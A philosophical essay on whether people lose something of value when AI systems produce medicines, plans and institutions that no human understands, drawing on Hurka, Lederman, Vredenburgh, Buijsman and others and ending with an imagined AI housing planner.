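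Few people would deny that reason is characteristic of humans, though AI systems may make it less distinctive. It is more doubtful that people need to grasp causes to use their reason fully. Hurka thinks that anyone who bases a belief on good evidence is exercising rationality. For him, a scientist who carefully builds a theory that fits her evidence but turns out to be false has done better than one who finds the truth by luck. The doctor in the incomprehensible future weighs the results of trials, so she is using her reason well.

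Hurka would also say that the doctor has knowledge in the full sense. He requires that the facts that make a belief true help to explain the evidence for it, as a sheep in a field explains why a walker sees one. Her belief meets this requirement, because the fact that the delay matters explains why patients who took the third drug early failed to recover.

She falls short in what Hurka calls significance. Like Ross, he ranks truths by how much they explain. He pictures someone's beliefs as a structure, with the general truths at the top explaining the ones below. In the comprehensible future, the doctor's one fact about the shut-down cells explains why the patient has to wait, why some other drugs would interfere, and why the delay lasts days rather than hours. Her counterpart may know all three facts, but only as separate facts, without a more general truth that explains them.

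If Hurka is right, some unexplained solutions are a much greater loss than others. Failing to understand a law of physics would be a large loss because the law explains so much else, while failing to understand a plan for stocking the woman's corner shop would be a small one. This ranking has trouble with some personal cases. A father who finally understands why his daughter stopped speaking to him has learned something that explains almost nothing else, yet he might value it more than understanding all of thermodynamics.

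### Curiosity

In Grimm's reconstruction, Kvanvig ties the value of understanding to the desire it satisfies:

1. People naturally want to make sense of things.
2. When they do make sense of something, that desire is satisfied and they can properly stop inquiring.
3. Whatever satisfies the desire in this way is valuable because it does.
4. So understanding is valuable.

Grimm isn't certain that Kvanvig would accept this version. He also avoids Kvanvig's word, "curiosity", because the argument needs a purely intellectual desire and people are often most curious about scandal.

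A moment of insight settles some questions. In a well-known puzzle, people have to join nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen, and anyone who suddenly sees how to do it can stop looking. But someone who thinks she has worked out how part of the world works usually has only the most likely explanation so far, and should keep an open mind. An astrologer who declares the matter closed has stopped inquiring too soon. Grimm thinks people want to actually make sense of the world, and no feeling can guarantee that they have.

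He also asks whether Kvanvig has the explanation backwards. People may want to make sense of things because it is good to do so, in which case the desire doesn't create the value. Water is valuable to a thirsty man largely because he wants it, but being fair to his children would still be valuable if he stopped caring about it. Kvanvig treats understanding as more like water, as something valuable largely because people want it.

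On this account, the woman at the clinic has lost something definite, because she asked why she had to wait and the doctor's reply gave her no reason to stop wondering. She would have lost nothing if she had never wondered.

### The hedonist and the desire theorist

A hedonist can explain most of what these philosophers have noticed by the pleasure understanding gives, without agreeing that it is good in itself. Grimm quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who called sudden insight a "mental orgasm". On the hedonist's view, people would rather understand the stars than the fall of a feather because the stars delight them more, and nobody treasures an insight about slugs because it gives little pleasure. This explanation needs only one kind of value. The hedonist's opponent has to claim that a healthy, happy woman who has forgotten she ever asked about the delay is still missing something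 in her life.

Hurka answers with Nozick's experience machine. He thinks a life in the machine falls short largely because the person has false beliefs about her place in the world and doesn't do any of the things she seems to be doing. The example may be enough to refute hedonism, though experiments with such cases have had mixed results. But it wouldn't help much in comparing the two futures, because people in the incomprehensible one aren't deceived about anything and really do what they think they are doing. One could reject hedonism and hold that truth and achievement are good in themselves without holding that understanding is.

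A desire theorist holds that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. She would say that the woman who asked about the delay is a little worse off for not getting an answer, but that another patient who took the same drugs without wondering about them is not. This position is attractive because it gives weight to curious people's desire to understand without implying that everyone else ought to share it.

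The desire theory also seems to imply that a society could solve the problem by raising children who never ask why, since people who didn't want understanding wouldn't be missing anything without it. Many people find this remedy worse than the problem, and not just because an incurious population would be easy to rule. People who can't have something often stop wanting it, and we don't usually conclude that they no longer lack it. A desire theorist can respond by counting only the desires people would have if they knew what each option was like. The answer then depends largely on whether most people, after a year of understanding how things work, would be sorry to go back. Nobody has tested this, and a fair test would be hard to design because a year of study might create the desire it was meant to test.

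People can also want things that lie outside their own lives. The woman may want somebody to understand the immunology without caring whether she does. If so, she gets what she wants when a researcher she will never meet works it out. She might even get it if a machine understands it.

### Whether an AI's understanding would count

In the incomprehensible future, no human understands the third drug, but the AI system that designed it may. If it does, in whatever sense a mind can, has anything been lost, or does the AI just have the understanding that humans would otherwise have had?

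Heidari and Mohseni consider a version of this objection. They say that scientific understanding belongs to a community, so a critic can ask why all its members have to be human. AI systems that can propose, explain and criticise scientific claims might be members too. Heidari and Mohseni reply that, even then, an AI system's understanding wouldn't count towards the human understanding that they think science is for. People pursue science for human ends, and they can't use understanding that only a machine has to explain, predict or contest anything. If the system can't pass its understanding on to people, the community doesn't share it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities have changed their minds about who belongs, and might one day admit AI systems.

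Heidari and Mohseni give a good account of why humans should keep doing science. But it doesn't show that an AI's understanding lacks final value, because they appeal mainly to what people can do with understanding and define the aim of science as human understanding from the start.

A civilisation in a distant galaxy might understand the human immune system perfectly but never contact us. Its knowledge would do nothing for the woman at the clinic. Someone might still feel that the universe is better because somebody in it understands the immune system. For that person, the value of understanding belongs to the world as a whole, so an AI system could supply it as well as the aliens could. A future in which no human understands AI-built solutions might therefore not lack that value.

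Grimm's mirroring argument leads in this direction, since it applies to minds in general, not only human ones. Its defenders might insist that the mind be conscious. Few people think the world improves when a programmer types Newton's formula into a computer, even though the program then represents how distance depends on time. Whether AI systems are conscious is disputed, so on this view it would also be uncertain how much value is missing from a future whose solutions no human understands.

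The other arguments place the value of understanding in the person who understands. If understanding is good because it perfects human nature, a machine can't do it for us. If it is good because it satisfies curiosity, the curious person has to be the one who understands. Friendship is similar, since other people's friendships don't make a lonely person less lonely.

But this is a problem for anyone who prefers the comprehensible future. If an AI's understanding does nothing for the woman because it isn't hers, then her doctor's understanding does nothing for her either. Even in the comprehensible future, most people don't understand most of what they rely on. Defenders of that future could say that understanding is valuable wherever it exists, but then they have to explain why an AI's understanding isn't enough. If they say instead that understanding is valuable because it improves the life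 of the person who has it, they have to admit that only a minority of lives would be much better for it.

There may be a position in between. People can share in something without doing all of it, as a second violinist shares in a symphony. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman writes that he works in a small backwater of human thought and can't follow the details of its greatest advances, but understands enough of them to feel part of a joint effort. He fears that the work of future AI systems would be as alien to him as human work is to a cockroach. If he is right, the woman gains something from living among people who understand. By following the doctor's two-sentence explanation, she could take a small part in what her society knows. She couldn't share in an understanding that no one could explain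 to her. An AI system that could explain its work would restore much of this, but then people would begin to understand that work, and the future would no longer be incomprehensible.

### Understanding without discovering

Lederman writes mainly about a different loss. As a child he learned to see scientists as heroes and discoveries as life's great prizes, and he dreads a world in which machines make all the discoveries first. He compares it to the end of polar exploration. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there.

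Lederman has come to think that being first doesn't matter in itself. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, which has saved an enormous number of lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had been any less good. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings, including the discoverer's joy, the problems it solves, and the understanding itself.

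The example is persuasive about priority but less so about discovery in a broader sense, because Fleming still found penicillin for himself, regardless of who had found it before him. A student who works out a proof that is already in the library contributes nothing to mathematics, but she may gain something she would have missed by reading it. Working it out could well be an achievement, and people in the comprehensible future could do the same, provided they don't look up the answer.

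Anyone who regrets the future with incomprehensible solutions because humans no longer make the great discoveries should regret the future with comprehensible ones just as much, since AI creates the solutions in both. Likewise, mathematicians who mourn losing the credit for the Riemann proof would still mourn that loss if they all understood the proof.

Lederman thinks it is plausibly good in itself to understand some things, such as truths about the nature of our existence and perhaps mathematics, even if someone or something else discovered them first. He suspects that understanding how penicillin works matters mainly because of what it allowed people to do. The kidney drug is much more like penicillin than like a truth about existence. On his view, then, we might miss fairly little if nobody understood medicines, power stations or supply chains, but we would miss more if nobody could follow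 the best mathematics or physics.

The division is less clear than it looks, because explaining penicillin is part of explaining how bacteria live, which is close to the question of what life is. But the division matches Hurka's ranking, which he reached in a different way.

None of this consoles Lederman much. He says he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it. He thinks his grief is reasonable, but that it is grief for his own way of life, not evidence that the future would be worse overall.

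### How much it weighs

Someone can accept that understanding is good in itself and still think it doesn't count for much. Ross thought virtue was worth more than any amount of knowledge or pleasure, and he ranked knowledge above pleasure in most cases. This ranking can make it sound as if people should give up a great deal of comfort for a little understanding.

Health isn't on Ross's list, because he didn't think it good in itself. But it does more than provide pleasure, which he ranked lowest. People need to be alive and reasonably well to be kind to anyone or to understand anything. An extra year of health usually brings some of every good that Ross recognised, so even someone who accepts his ranking has reason to give health a lot of weight.

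The number of people who benefit also matters, because a small benefit to everyone can easily outweigh a large benefit to a few. Suppose a country has ten million people, including 20,000 specialists who would understand the solutions if anyone did. If this understanding were worth as much to each specialist as five extra years of health, which is a generous assumption, the total would be 100,000 healthy years. A treatment that gave everyone in the country four more healthy days would add about 110,000. These figures are invented, and they leave out anything other people gain by sharing in what the specialists know, as well as any value that belongs to the society as a whole. Those might be large, but nobody has a way of measuring them.

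So if the woman has to choose between a drug that her doctor can explain and one that works noticeably better, she should probably take the better drug, but that wouldn't mean the explanation was worthless. Pritchard makes the same point about Turner's painting *Rain, Steam and Speed*. If someone could save a child's life only by burning the painting, he should burn it, but he would still have destroyed something precious.

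Lederman gives a gentler example from Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled, and every stretch of the path up to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places they pass, and they no longer speak the dialect. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for this, but he has never heard even the old people wish to go back fifty years, when they couldn't always be sure of a meal.

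## What people would still understand, and whether institutions are a special case

How much people would lose in an incomprehensible future also depends on what they would still understand. They would still know why the seasons change and how a measles vaccine works, and students could still learn calculus, evolution and the chemistry of bread. People would also understand each other about as well as they do now. A son could work out why his father stopped speaking to his uncle, and anyone who read *Emma* could see why its heroine is so slow to notice whom she loves. Anyone who cared to study poems, card games, old buildings or the French Revolution could still understand them.

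Nobody can explain the new medicine, the power supply or the economic plan. That list is shorter than the name "incomprehensible future" suggests, but these gaps make other things harder to understand too. Suppose a historian in that future wants to know why a port town emptied within ten years. She finds that the economic plan moved the docks sixty miles north, but she can't find out why. Historians today also face gaps, often because somebody burned the letters, but they can usually guess at people's motives. Similarly, a man may fully understand why his neighbour is unhappy in her new job but not why the job exists.

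Old science would also explain less and less of what people use. Suppose that each year AI-built things replace, say, 5% of the human-designed things still in use. People could then understand about 60% of what they use after ten years, 36% after twenty, and 8% after fifty. They would know as much physics as ever, but little of it would help them explain an AI-built power station.

### What there would be left to do

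In "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*, Ted Chiang (2000) imagines scientists in roughly this position. He wrote it as an editorial in a future scientific journal. Metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains formed, now do all the original research and share it directly from brain to brain. The journal has received no original research for 25 years.

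Some human scientists have quit, and the rest interpret what the metahumans have done. They decipher translated papers, take devices apart to find out what physical principles they rely on, and measure the neutrinos from a collider under the Gobi Desert. The scientists don't know how the neutrino detector works, because it is also a metahuman device.

Chiang's editorialist mentions critics who call interpretation a waste of time, comparing it to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get steel tools from Europe. He answers that humans aren't competing with anyone, since everybody has plenty, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. He also thinks one practical reason would be enough by itself, which is that humans might spot a use that the metahumans have overlooked, such as a treatment that would let ordinary people raise their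 intelligence step by step.

The practical reason doesn't apply in the incomprehensible future, because the AI systems there overlook nothing that would benefit people. The other reason does apply, but each time an interpreter succeeds, the future becomes a little less incomprehensible. So people there could do the same work as the interpreters, and even share their hopes, but they could achieve hardly any of their results.

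The saddest loss in Chiang's story is parents' understanding of their own children. Parents who choose the gene therapy must either let their child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child out of it, which is a terrible deprivation for a metahuman. Hardly any parents choose the therapy any more. People living with AI-built solutions they can't understand would still understand their children, and most parents would probably give up understanding particle physics to keep that.

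Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, is more worried about tools. In *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) he points out that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes, while people today are surrounded by tools they neither understand nor could make. He accepts that civilisation currently depends on specialists, but he thinks a richer society could reverse the trend and let people spend their lives acquiring new strengths instead of relying on things outside themselves.

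Yudkowsky objects to people losing both understanding and self-reliance, but a person can have one without the other. The Tukanoans could prepare manioc without understanding why the method worked, and an engineer can understand a jet engine that she could never build alone. AI builds the solutions in both the comprehensible and the incomprehensible future, so only the lack of understanding counts against the incomprehensible one in particular. One of Yudkowsky's readers said that hunter-gatherers divided their labour too, so few of them lived by their own strength. Another asked who would want to make all their own tools when they could buy good ones and get on with their lives.

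People who live with AI-built solutions that no human understands can still surround themselves with some things they do understand. Someone can whittle a flute and understand it as well as any hunter-gatherer did, even if she can't understand the drug that keeps her well enough to play it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), describes a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Both futures come close to this. According to *A Solved World*, Arena Magazine's review of the book, Bostrom finds that many activities people call valuable in themselves lose their appeal once they stop being useful. Even raising children becomes harder to justify if an AI nanny would do it better.

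A sceptic could use this finding against the comprehensible future. If people there would gradually stop caring how their medicines work because nothing depends on it, perhaps they cared mainly about the uses all along. That is a fair inference about their motives but a weaker argument about the value of understanding. People also lose interest in old friends who live too far away to help, and few of us think those friendships were valuable only for the help.

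### Whether the frontier matters more

*Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two ways science might end for humans in a solved world. They might already have all the discoveries worth having, or the remaining ones might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter to interpret the results. In either case, people would make no new discoveries but could still contemplate the old ones.

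Someone who finds these endings equally sad misses the activity of discovering things. If they find it worse when the explanations exist but are out of reach, they mind not having the explanations, which is the complaint that applies to a future people can't understand.

An explanation isn't worth more just because it is newer. Two societies might be unable to explain the same number of facts. One understands everything humans had discovered by 2030 but nothing since, while the other follows the latest research but no longer understands geology. Hurka's ranking doesn't place the second society higher, because a truth doesn't explain more by being recent. Geology explains mountains, earthquakes and coal, whereas knowing how the latest kidney drug works explains very little else. Old explanations are also new to anyone who hasn't learned them. A twelve-year-old can discover why the sky is blue,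 and she couldn't learn all of existing science in a lifetime.

Someone who lived much longer might run out of things to understand. The Astral Codex Ten review contrasts Shakespeare, who might hold no more surprises after a few decades of study, with a cup of tea, which could be as enjoyable on someone's two-hundredth birthday as ever. If understanding is more like Shakespeare than like tea, people with very long lives would keep needing new things to understand.

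For people with ordinary lifespans, then, an insight at the frontier seems worth no more than a comparable insight elsewhere. But a society that has lost geology can get it back from a library, and its loss doesn't grow in the meantime. The society that stopped in 2030 falls further behind each year, and its people depend on more and more things that it can't explain.

### Why a rule might differ from a drug

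A drug acts on a patient's cells whether or not she knows how, but many rules work only because people know them. A speed limit wouldn't slow drivers down if nobody had heard of it.

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky says he used to think it silly for judges to follow precedents set by less well-informed predecessors. He came to admire the principle when he learned that one of its purposes is to let people predict what courts will do, so that they can plan their lives. He suggests that a vastly more intelligent being could similarly help people by giving them a world with better rules that are stable and clear enough to use. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, he says, because people understand gravity and know that it has no exceptions.

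Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes a fuller case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. The authorities arrest him and execute him a year later without ever telling him the charge. He has no say in the rules, can't adjust his conduct to them, and can't show that the court has made a mistake. Vredenburgh says he lacks *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to those in charge, plan around their rules, and hold them to account. She argues that an institution with power over people who can't avoid it is fair and legitimate only if those people have this ability.

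One of her real cases is Washington, D.C., which used a complex, secret model to judge its teachers and fired some who scored badly. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify using a measure it couldn't explain.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people the general rule, the main reasons for it, and some idea of how to satisfy it, with free experts to help, but don't have to explain every calculation. In Australia, the government used a program to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers seemed to have been earning in weeks when they had no work, and the government billed many of them for money they didn't owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their bills without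 knowing exactly how the program had handled their case.

All of this is about protecting people from mistakes, unfairness and the abuse of power. In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Vredenburgh supposes that they no longer need protection. A trustworthy oracle tells you that your unjust society will be just within five years, and it is right. An algorithm now administers the laws and shares out benefits and burdens with perfect justice, but it is too complex for any human to understand. Vredenburgh thinks many people will still find something wrong with this society. Her explanation, which draws on Hegel's idea of being at home in one's social world, goes roughly like this:

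1. People can't help taking some attitude towards the institutions that shape their lives, such as endorsing them, resisting them or going along with them.
2. It is good for its own sake that this attitude fits what the institutions are really like and rests on reasons that the person can see.
3. Understanding why the institutions are just or unjust is part of having such an attitude, and not merely a way of acquiring it.
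4. So understanding them is valuable for its own sake.

In support of the second step, Vredenburgh says that if someone is pretending to be your friend for personal gain, it is better to know and adjust your feelings than to stay happily deceived. But the citizens of the just society aren't deceived, and if they endorse their institutions because the oracle vouches for them, their attitude fits the institutions. Her argument therefore depends on the idea that they should also see why the institutions deserve endorsement. That idea has some appeal, since a man who admired his wife only because a reliable matchmaker told him she was admirable would be missing something, even if the matchmaker was right.

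John Rawls included a related requirement, publicity, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In what he called a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that everyone else accepts them, and knows that the main institutions live up to them. Vredenburgh traces the requirement to governments' use of force, which violates people's autonomy unless they can endorse the government as legitimate. In a society where people disagree about much else, the justification has to be one they can share.

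Heidari and Mohseni add an argument about self-government. Even if an AI system could predict the result of an election with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They use this example to argue that people should choose the questions science pursues even if an AI knew their values perfectly, but the argument applies at least as well to housing.

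### A planner that houses everyone fairly

Suppose the city where the woman from the clinic lives has an AI planner that assigns homes. The citizens voted for its broad aims, which are to house everybody, put people in the greatest need first, and keep families near their children's schools. The planner achieves these aims better than any human housing office ever did. Auditors find that people with similar needs wait equally long, whatever their background, and the citizens can vote to get rid of the planner. But it weighs thousands of considerations in a way that nobody can follow or sum up.

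The woman asks for a flat near her sister and gets one across the river. In the comprehensible future, a housing officer explains that the flat near her sister was the district's only empty one with a lift, so it went to a man who uses a wheelchair. In the incomprehensible future, the officer can look up who got the flat but can't tell her why he got it and she didn't.

She can still do much of what Josef K. couldn't. She can find out from the planner that she would get a flat near her sister if she gave up her second bedroom, and plan around that. She can tell it what matters to her, correct a mistake in her file and ask for a new decision. Like the beginner with the chess database, she can do a lot by looking up results.

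But she can't dispute the planner's reasoning. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that someone may accept every fact behind a decision and still think the argument from those facts was bad. Perhaps the planner gave weight to the tram that runs from her door to her sister's. Had she known this, she might have replied that a tram is no use at three in the morning to somebody who has just recovered from kidney disease. She can still tell the planner so, but she will never know whether it bears on the decision.

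Taylor would probably not think this matters much if the outcome is fair. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), she argues that the explanations people want from automated systems may be impossible to get, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes.

Judging by outcomes works well for the kidney drug, because everyone agrees on what a good outcome is. But the aims of the housing plan conflict, as when a child's place at a good school has to be weighed against a grandmother's trouble with stairs. The planner settles thousands of such conflicts and so decides what "fair" means in that city. The citizens have voted for the aims but not for this way of balancing them, and they can't vote on it because nobody can say what it is. So people are not quite choosing the ends and leaving only the means to AI. Heidari and Mohseni are right about this kind of institution, and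 a city that relies on such a planner is less free than one that understands how its homes are shared out. The two futures then differ in freedom as well as in understanding.

### The rule and the mechanism

The citizens could solve most of this problem without understanding how the planner works inside. They could require it to follow a published rule that puts medical need first, then children's schools, then closeness to relatives. The rule would also require that no two households could both gain by swapping homes, unless the swap would break those priorities. For 10,000 households and 10,000 homes, the number of possible assignments has 35,660 digits, so no human could follow the planner's search for a good one. But anyone could understand the rule, argue that relatives should come before schools, and vote to change the order.

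Vredenburgh agrees that knowing the rule and its purpose is usually enough. If access to money shouldn't decide who stays in jail before a trial, she says, a prisoner doesn't need to know how an algorithm calculated his bail. Sometimes people need more detail about the rule. When the US state of Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of applications it denied doubled to more than a million in three years. People didn't need to read the code to learn that the new system treated any paperwork error as a "failure to cooperate". Knowing this helps because it suggests that the system served to police poor people rather than to help them.

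Vredenburgh thinks critics worry too much about algorithms nobody can follow, and too little about workers whom companies keep isolated and uninformed. Someone who labels pictures for an online platform may never learn what the pictures are for. A simple program could leave her just as uninformed as a complicated one.

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, goes further and argues that explanations are valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, summarises Colaner's reasons: such systems threaten people's ability to take part in decisions, their knowledge of how the systems affect them, and their chance to realise themselves by making decisions. The last reason is close to the perfectionist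 argument.

Colaner claims that explanations are intrinsically valuable. Khalili objects that an explanation that helps terrorists plan an attack isn't good, however much it adds to their knowledge or participation. But this shows only that an explanation's value depends on circumstances, as the value of Korsgaard's mink coat does. The objection doesn't refute Colaner's claim if by "intrinsic" he means final value.

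Khalili sees nothing wrong with using a car or an LED screen without knowing how it works, but he worries about opaque systems that make decisions about people's lives. He thinks these systems suit users who don't ask for reasons and will gradually produce more such users.

Buijsman's opponents say that accuracy is what counts, and part of his reply is that an accurate system often doesn't lead to accurate decisions. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55.5% right without help. Others, advised by a program that was right 86% of the time, got only 53.9%, because they usually stuck to their own answer when they disagreed with the program. In another study, recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Explanations might help people judge when to follow the advice, though Buijsman admits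 that current methods of explaining AI have mostly failed to do so.

These findings don't apply to the housing planner, which by assumption gets good results. Buijsman's other reasons do, because he thinks it would matter whether people could steer the outcomes even if the outcomes were the same. He concludes that somebody must be able to explain the decision, which doesn't require explaining the AI. A housing officer could use an opaque system to predict which buildings will need repairs, and then decide who lives where for her own reasons, which she can explain.

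The arguments give understanding different kinds of value:

| Argument | What understanding contributes | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh on self-advocacy | People can influence, follow and contest the rules | Mostly instrumental |
| Vredenburgh on being at home in society | People see for themselves why their institutions deserve support or resistance | Final |
| Rawls on publicity | Citizens can endorse the power that others hold over them | Part of legitimacy |
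| Heidari and Mohseni on self-government | Citizens know what they are deciding | Part of freedom |
| Colaner on dehumanising systems | People take part in decisions, know how these affect them, and develop by making them | Final |
| Buijsman on outcomes | People make better decisions and correct mistakes | Instrumental |
| Buijsman on procedures | People keep control of their own lives | Part of freedom |

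Someone who values freedom for its own sake must also value its parts, so where understanding is part of freedom, it is valuable as more than a means. But its value is then already included in the value of freedom. A critic who has already counted the planner's city as less free can't count the missing understanding as a further loss unless she also accepts an argument like Vredenburgh's or Colaner's.

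### Tax codes and central banks

A defender of the planner might reply that people already live under rules they don't understand. Few taxpayers have read the tax code, and few people with a mortgage could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. We don't normally think this makes them unfree or strangers in their own society.

Yudkowsky concedes in *Free to Optimize* that modern legal systems fail his test, since no one person can know all the regulations. In the comments, one reader proposes a constitutional rule that a person must be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another thinks a good tax code would take about a page. A third replies that any set of deductions a legislature could pass would be longer, and that a single popular tax credit already fills several pages.

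But somebody understands each part of the tax code. An accountant can show a baker, line by line, why she owes £412, and a politician can say what a deduction is for and whether it still serves that purpose. When two provisions combine to leave someone who earns a little more with less, an expert can find them and a legislature can change one, but nobody in the planner's city could do this.

Central banks are a better example for the defender, because economists still disagree about how interest rates affect prices. The people who set the rate don't fully understand the mechanism, but they publish an inflation target, give reasons for each decision and answer hostile questions about it. So the public gets the rule and the reasons without the mechanism, as they would from the planner with a published rule. A central bank that set interest rates on an oracle's advice, and could say only that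 the oracle was always right, would be much more like the original planner. Most people would find that alarming, though much of their alarm would be about risk.

The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because many people already suffer from rules that nobody explains to them. *The Right to Explanation* quotes an Indiana state senator who recalled that people on welfare could once call a caseworker to find out which form they had forgotten to sign. After the state automated the system, they had nobody to call. The rules had probably been just as obscure to most of them before, but now they had lost the person who could explain them.

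Using a published rule may mean treating more people unfairly. On a conference poster for *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh holds that explanations carry weight even against claims of fairness. Suppose that in allocating flats in a city of 100,000 households, the planner that nobody understands treats 1,000 households unfairly, and one that follows a published rule treats 1,500 unfairly. The citizens could reasonably choose the published rule, because they could see where it goes wrong and amend it, and might soon bring the number below 1,000. If they could never improve it, they would have to explain to 500 families why the city had knowingly treated them worse than it needed to, and those families might well say that they would rather have been given a flat.
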